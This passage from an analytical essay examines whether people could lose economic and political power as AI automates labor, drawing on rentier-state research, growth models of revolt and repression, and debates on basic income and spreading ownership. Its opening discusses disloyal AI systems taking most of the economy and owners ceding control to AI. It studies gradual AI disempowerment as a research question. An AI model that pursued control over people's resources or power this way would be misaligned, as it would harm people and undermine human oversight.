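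This story still involves misalignment, so it fits Davidson's description. But it shows that people could lose most of the economy even if researchers knew how to build loyal AI systems. The outcome depends on how much performance an owner gives up for loyalty. If the loyal system earned 36%, the owner would choose it and the human share would stay at 100%. Nobody knows how large the performance gap will be, and governments could also ban the disloyal system.

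People could also give up control on purpose, and a perfectly loyal AI system would carry out their wish. The same author imagines someone who accepts a deal in which she is rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which her AI system does as it pleases with everything she owns. In Korinek and Suh's model, people discount the future at 4% a year, so all the years after the first century count for less than 2% of the total in their plans. An owner who thought this way could accept such a deal in return for a fairly small advantage today, and her rivals might feel they had to do the same. Others might give up control because they came to believe that AI systems deserve to inherit the world.

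Davidson doubts that many people would choose this, particularly if they expected to live for a very long time. People who refused could keep their share by having their own AI systems save and invest for them. Like the patient families and foundations in the example, they might eventually own nearly all the capital still in human hands. If only a few people refused, ownership of that capital would be extremely concentrated, which is the other half of Davidson's claim.

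Someone who owns nothing would have no market income whether the capital belonged to a few people or to AI systems, so the difference may matter little to her at first. Davidson thinks keeping everyone alive would cost a small group of owners very little. A commenter agreed that they could easily afford it but doubted that they would keep choosing to, since they might prefer to use the land and energy for something other than supporting billions of people as they are now.

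## Whether political power depends on labor's place in the economy

Whether a small group of owners would have to support everyone else depends partly on whether the owners need other people or have reason to fear them. Growth models usually leave out both factors. When labor's share of income falls to zero in such a model, people stop earning wages, but the model doesn't include any effect on their rights.

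Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, makes a similar argument about elites. He writes that owners of capital have depended on workers throughout history, and that once AI and robots end that dependence, elites will have reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome.

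Others expect people to keep their political rights even if their labor loses its economic value. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that political disempowerment has political remedies, because people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The disagreement is about whether those rights would survive under a government that no longer needed the people who held them.

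### Why rulers shared power

The sociologist Charles Tilly traced much of Europe's representative government to war. Kings needed money and soldiers for their wars, and their subjects could demand something in return, such as a parliament that had to approve taxes. Rulers who could get money and weapons elsewhere had less need to bargain. Tilly thought this helped explain why armies became powerful in many states that gained independence in the twentieth century.

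Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that nineteenth-century elites gave ordinary people the vote to prevent revolution. Simply paying people wouldn't have worked, because a payment now doesn't guarantee another one later.

Suppose a revolution would gain the poor 5 a year, but they are organized enough to threaten revolt only one year in ten, and the elite can pay them at most 20 in such a year. If the elite pays only when threatened, the poor receive at most 2 a year on average, so they do better by revolting while they can. The vote makes a promise of future payments believable because it lets the poor tax the elite every year. Once those taxes bring them more than 5 a year, they have no reason to revolt.

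In Tilly's account, kings needed their subjects, while in Acemoglu and Robinson's, elites feared them. AI could remove either the need or the fear without removing the other, and the labor share is a poor measure of both. The US armed forces have about 1.3 million active members, less than 1% of the country's labor force. If machines did all other work, wages would be a negligible share of income, but the government would still depend on soldiers who could refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines replaced only soldiers and police, the labor share would barely change, but the government would no longer depend on people who could refuse such an order.

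### What oil does to governments

Some governments already live on income that their citizens do little to produce. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the theory of these rentier states in the 1980s, mainly from Arab oil exporters. The government receives the oil money directly, and few citizens work in the industry that earns it. Because the government doesn't need to tax people much, they have less of a claim to decide how it spends. Beblawi and Luciani expected rulers to prevent unrest by providing generous public services.

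In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply this theory to AI, with a bleaker view of how rulers would behave. They argue that states and companies look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten a ruler's hold on power. Schools, roads and fair courts make workers more productive, so they partly pay for themselves. If AI does the work, that return disappears and governments collect their revenue from AI companies instead. Drago and Laine accept that parents might still prefer human teachers, but the government would no longer gain anything by funding the schools.

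The evidence from oil states is mixed. In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 countries using data from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for differences such as income. He found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money could tax little and spend freely. They could also pay for stronger security forces. And their people were slower to move into the industrial and service jobs that often precede demands for democracy.

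Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this result in 2011. They argued that a comparison between countries could mistake the effects of older conditions, such as a long history of autocracy, for an effect of oil. They therefore followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on resources. In some of their results, greater reliance was associated with more democracy.

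Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that oil's harmful effect on democracy appeared only from the late 1970s. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil. Governments in many producing countries nationalized the industry and began collecting most of the money. If they are right, oil harms democracy mainly when the income goes straight to the state.

How democratic a country was before it found oil also seems to matter. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

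Two autocracies with similar oil wealth can also treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received just over $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

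Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Rulers would rather keep the money, but a credible threat can push them to build a welfare state. Neither ruler needed his people's taxes, but Oman's sultan had more reason to fear a revolt because he took power in 1970, during a rebellion in the south of the country.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's government revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, and mining provides about a third of the Democratic Republic of the Congo's. But although Norway and the DRC get similar shares of their revenue from these resources, about 73% of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day. We can infer very little about how a government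 treats people from its sources of revenue unless we also know what institutions it has.

### Norway and Alaska

*Resolving the automation paradox* warns that democracies could become unstable if workers own little capital, and gives Norway's public investment fund as a counterexample. Norway has put much of its oil revenue into the fund, which is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per resident. Before it found oil in the 1960s, Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service, little corruption and an active press.

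Alaska also had working institutions before oil companies found its giant Prudhoe Bay field in 1968. It had become a US state in 1959. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to create a permanent fund from part of the oil revenue, and nearly all residents have received a yearly dividend from it since 1982. But Alaska is an easier case than an independent country, because it operates under the federal constitution and its residents can move to another state.

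These cases suggest that democratic institutions can survive a large income that citizens do little to produce, but they don't show whether the institutions could survive once the state needed nothing from its citizens. About 70% of the Norwegian government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still staff the country's army, police and courts. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who advised the country's finance ministry, doubts that countries at a different stage of political development could easily copy Norway's example.

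### How far an oil state resembles an automated economy

An oil state still needs many people to run the wells, guard the palace and process the paperwork. With full automation, machines could do all of this, so the record of oil states may understate the danger. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and their people's skills, as Saudi Arabia is now trying to do. Drago and Laine expect no such pressure in an AI economy, because AI doesn't run out and keeps improving.

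Another difference, which could make an automated economy safer, is that oil usually belongs to the state, while AI profits would go first to companies and their shareholders. That is closer to the period before nationalization, when, if Ross and Andersen are right, oil did less harm to democracy. A government that wanted the money would have to tax the companies. By Tilly's reasoning, it would then have to bargain with the shareholders, which would protect most people only if most people owned shares.

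*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on tokens (the small chunks of text that AI models process), names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is plainly untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, where rulers have shared a good deal of the oil money without sharing much power. A better warning from these two countries is that people can be comfortable and still have little say in government.

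### Growth models with politics in them

Some recent models do include politics. In *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), an elite chooses how much to redistribute and everyone else chooses whether to revolt. The elite redistributes just enough to make revolt not worthwhile, so no revolt happens, but the threat of one determines how much everyone else gets. By the same logic, the elite could redistribute less if surveillance or autonomous weapons made revolt hopeless. The model assumes that the elite knows exactly how much is enough. A less certain elite could redistribute too little and set off a revolt.

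Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, combine revolt with a task model of automation and capital growth. Capitalists own all the capital and workers live on wages. A revolt succeeds if enough workers join, but each worker has only a rough idea of how strong the regime is, so she has to guess what the others will do. If it succeeds, the workers take the capital. Leaving out the direct costs of revolting, the chance that the regime survives is:

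**chance of survival = labor share / (β × capital share)**

Here β measures how attractive a successful revolt is to workers. They have more to lose by revolting when labor's share of income is higher, and more to gain when capital's share is higher. If β is 2, the regime's chance of surviving is 75% when labor receives 60% of income, 50% when labor receives half, and 12.5% when labor receives a fifth.

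Automation therefore makes revolt more likely in this model, which seems to count against disempowerment. But the model also includes a state that acts on the owners' behalf and can limit automation, redistribute or repress, because a company that automates ignores the political risk it creates for other owners.

If the state can only limit automation, it ends up maximizing total wages, and the owners protect wages purely out of self-interest. Their expected income is their capital income multiplied by the chance of keeping it. In the formula, a higher capital share lowers that chance in proportion, so the capital share cancels out and their expected income equals total wages divided by β.

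Redistribution and repression let the owners automate more. Redistribution takes the form of public services, which workers lose if they join a revolt. Repression uses up a fixed fraction of output and makes a successful revolt unlikely. As capital accumulates and labor's share falls towards zero, wages stop giving workers a reason to stay loyal, and only public services still do. The owners' chance of staying in power is then proportional to the tax rate, and they keep the income left after tax. The best rate for them is 50%, because above that the income they lose outweighs the added safety.

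Here is how the two policies compare in that limit, using parameter values from one of the paper's illustrations:

| | Redistribution | Repression |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output the owners keep if they survive | 50% | 40% |
| Chance that the regime survives each period | 60% | 95% |
| Owners' expected share of output | 30% | 38% |

Repression is better for the owners here even though it uses up 60% of output. It is also hard to make repression unattractive to them, because under redistribution they can never expect to keep more than half of output in the long run. If repression leaves a 5% chance of successful revolt, it is always the better choice for them when it uses up less than about 47% of output.

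Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the economy ends up with repression unless repression is very expensive or the threat of revolt is very weak. The state may begin with redistribution and switch to repression once the economy has enough capital. Letting companies create new tasks for workers doesn't change the point at which the state switches.

Starting from a democracy doesn't necessarily prevent this. In an extension of the model, voters tax the owners as heavily as they can, and the owners can stage a coup and set up a repressive state. In the long run, a coup pays if:

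**tax rate > 1 − (1 − chance of revolt) × (1 − cost of repression)**

If the chance of revolt is 5% and repression costs 40% of output, the owners accept taxes of up to 43%. If AI surveillance cut the cost of repression to 10%, they would accept only about 15%. Acemoglu and colleagues note that AI could make repression cheaper, which would strengthen their conclusion. In this model, the taxes that could make living standards more equal could also give owners a reason to end democracy.

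The model depends on a sharp division between people who own all the capital and people who own none. A worker with a large shareholding would have less to gain from a revolt and something to lose. The model also assumes that a single state acts for all the owners, although real owners compete and disagree, and some would fear a repressive state too. Finally, it assumes that redistribution never makes the regime completely safe, which gives repression a built-in advantage.

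Governments have responded to workers' protests in different ways. Acemoglu and colleagues report that Mexico's government used repression when miners feared for their jobs, while the US government found new ways to compensate miners in response to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943. Brazil combined some repression with redistribution during land protests in the 1990s. But all three governments still needed many of their people to work.

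Models in which elections keep working give more hopeful results. In Roy and Saha (2025), parties compete for votes by promising to limit automation or share its gains. If automation is productive enough, democracies automate as much as they can and distribute the entire gain among the working population. Most workers can then expect to earn more than their old wage. If the gains are small, democracies restrict automation to protect skilled workers, including the typical voter, and give nothing to the less skilled workers who lose out.

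*Towards a Political Economy of Automation* (Jacobs and Zamparelli, 2025) compares one vote per person with one vote per dollar. When wealth is more concentrated than labor, one vote per person leads to less automation than would maximize output, while one vote per dollar may lead to too much. Using US data, the paper finds that the choice of political system substantially changes the labor share. Political power can therefore influence the labor share as well as depend on it.

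Keeping elections also doesn't guarantee redistribution. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, finds that democracy doesn't consistently lower inequality after taxes. Democracy can change the economy in ways that raise inequality, especially where land ownership is very unequal.

In *Automation and Repression*, those in charge are always human, so the model supports Davidson's worry about concentrated power rather than the worry that all humans will be disempowered. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that states could lose their incentive to serve most citizens, but suggests that everyone could have an AI system to represent their political interests. These systems would help people understand what was happening to them, but wouldn't give the government a reason to listen to them.

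### The power to destroy

Trammell and Patel reject the idea that democracy must end when labor loses its value. They address a version of Acemoglu and Robinson's argument in which industrialization gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organize, and political power followed. If this fully explained democracy, the only way to save it would be to steer technology so that production always needed workers, which Trammell and Patel consider hopeless.

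Trammell and Patel reply that real power can come from being "necessary for production" or from being "sufficient for destruction". AI might end the need for workers while giving more people the power to destroy, for instance by making biological weapons easier to create. A disgruntled worker could then threaten to release a virus unless the rich paid him $100,000 a year. That would be illegal, but Trammell and Patel call this a political obstacle rather than a technological one. They don't want people to be able to threaten the world with catastrophe, but they think that, with some imagination, it should be possible to design a system in which everyone has enough power to demand a say.

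They compare this to physical fitness, which used to be a by-product of work. When work became less physical, many people became less fit, and the solution was to go to the gym rather than return to farm work. Democracy might likewise need deliberate upkeep once the economy stops producing it as a by-product.

In a comment on the essay, Kulveit replied that human control of the state depends on people running the government, serving in the police and army, being able to revolt, and voting in elections. He expects AI to weaken all of these at about the same time as the labor share falls.

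He also raises two objections to relying on the threat of destruction. First, biological weapons mostly endanger people, so they threaten a state less as more of it runs on machines. People can hurt one another far more easily than they can damage a data center in orbit. Second, if the threat did work, every free person would be a danger to the state, giving it a reason to restrain or shrink its population. In his extreme example, the state keeps a smaller population as brains in vats because they are easier to protect. He doesn't rule out violence in the short term, but he expects predictive policing and better coordination among AI systems to make successful revolt harder over time.

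The first objection is strongest if no humans are left in charge, because a virus would still frighten a small human elite, at least until its members could isolate themselves. The second objection is more serious and applies whoever is in charge. If one person in ten million were willing to carry out such a threat in a given year, a country of 340 million people would face about 34 attempts a year. Any government would try to stop these attempts, and most citizens would want it to.

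Widespread power to destroy also isn't much like democracy, because a weapon that one person can use gives influence to whoever is most willing to use it, however few people agree with them. A strike, by contrast, works only if many people join, so it gives influence to causes that many people support.

Kulveit's reply is weaker against the idea of preserving democracy by design, because Norway shows that institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them. But Trammell and Patel don't describe the design. A gym works because its members can decide to go, and citizens would likewise have to act while they still had leverage.

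### Depending on the state

Redistribution doesn't restore that leverage, as Kulveit and colleagues argue in their "shifted burden" objection. A worker who loses her job can look for another employer, but someone who lives on a basic income depends on one payer and has nothing to withhold from it.

Alaska's dividend shows the problem on a small scale. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, from roughly $2,000 to $1,000 a person, to help close a budget gap. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year because the constitution protects the fund's savings but not the payments. A candidate who promised to restore the full dividend won the next governor's election, though later payments have mostly stayed below what the old formula would have paid. Voters had some influence, but the payment depended on a political decision every year.

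One possible reply is that retired people in rich democracies do little paid work and often live mainly on public pensions, yet politicians compete hard for their votes. A group can therefore stay powerful without being economically useful, as long as elections decide who governs. But retired people live in states that still need workers, and those workers have a reason to protect them because they expect to retire themselves. If nobody worked, no group would have the leverage that comes from being needed for its labor.

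Another reply is to have several payers. *Automation and Political Power* proposes that each country could independently pay everyone on Earth, or that unrelated funds within one country could do so, each run by different people or AI systems. If each payer has a 10% chance of stopping its payments during a decade, someone with one payer has a 10% chance of losing all her payments. With five independent payers, that chance falls to one in 100,000, although her average loss is the same. This protection requires that no single government can order all five to stop, since that power could raise the chance back to 10%.

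The best reply is to spread ownership of capital. Trammell and Patel argue that only this would keep real power widely distributed, and that this distribution of power is presumably the main reason to keep private property in an automated economy. Under broad ownership, a government that needed money would have to get it from citizens, so it would have to bargain with them as Tilly describes. Broad ownership would also weaken the conflict described in *Automation and Repression*, since fewer people would gain from a revolt and fewer owners would gain from preventing one by force.

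Widespread ownership of capital would still leave the owners dependent on the state to enforce their claims. But taking property from millions of people is more visible than failing to renew a payment, and it would give all of them a reason to resist at once. How much their resistance mattered would depend on who controlled the police and the army, or the machines that had replaced them.

*Position* argues for taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The same timing makes sense for spreading ownership, but a later government could repeal either measure. Drago and Laine make a similar point about autocracies like Oman, which can go back to repression once the threat that made them generous has passed. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the vote worked as a promise because elites couldn't easily take it back. It was hard to take back partly because the new voters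 could still strike, refuse to pay taxes and refuse to fight.
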